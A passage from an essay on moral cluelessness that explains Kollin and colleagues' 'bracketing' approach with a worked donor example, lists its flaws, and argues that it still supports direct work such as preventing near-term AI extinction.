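Another common reply is that we can at least be sure about lock-in. If extinction is bad and a permanent good government is good, we know which to aim for. Kollin and colleagues answer that we still don't know what our actions will do. Nuclear disarmament could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, research to prevent pandemics could help someone make a bioweapon, and warnings about a catastrophe could give someone the idea of causing it.

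Their solution is to set aside, or "bracket", the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. In one of their examples, a donor can either buy mosquito nets, which are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, or pay for a treat worth 1 to a child who is seriously ill. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 otherwise. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor pays for the treat, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor buys nets. The total expected value is 6 for the treat and between −60 and 15 for the nets, so neither is clearly better. If the donor sets aside the effects on future generations, the nets are better because they are worth 10 and the treat is worth 1.

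Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near future over trying to shape the distant one. But bracketing has problems. It can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, and its advice depends on whether we set aside particular people or particular regions of space and time.

I think the argument for cluelessness is strongest against confident claims about the distant future, and weaker against work with a clear and direct purpose. In the discussion with St. Jules, Byrnes compared someone who gives up on such work to a firefighter who won't spray a burning wall because nobody can foresee all the effects of wetting it. Training an AI not to enjoy cruelty could backfire, but we have a much better idea of how it would help than of how it would do harm.

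Bracketing could also make preventing extinction a priority again, for different reasons from Bostrom's. If AI might kill everyone within a few years, the victims would include the eight billion people alive now, and we aren't clueless about whether their deaths would be bad for them. The same reasoning would support protecting them from slavery and torture. Digital minds that might exist in a million years would probably count for nothing in the decision, however much they might suffer.
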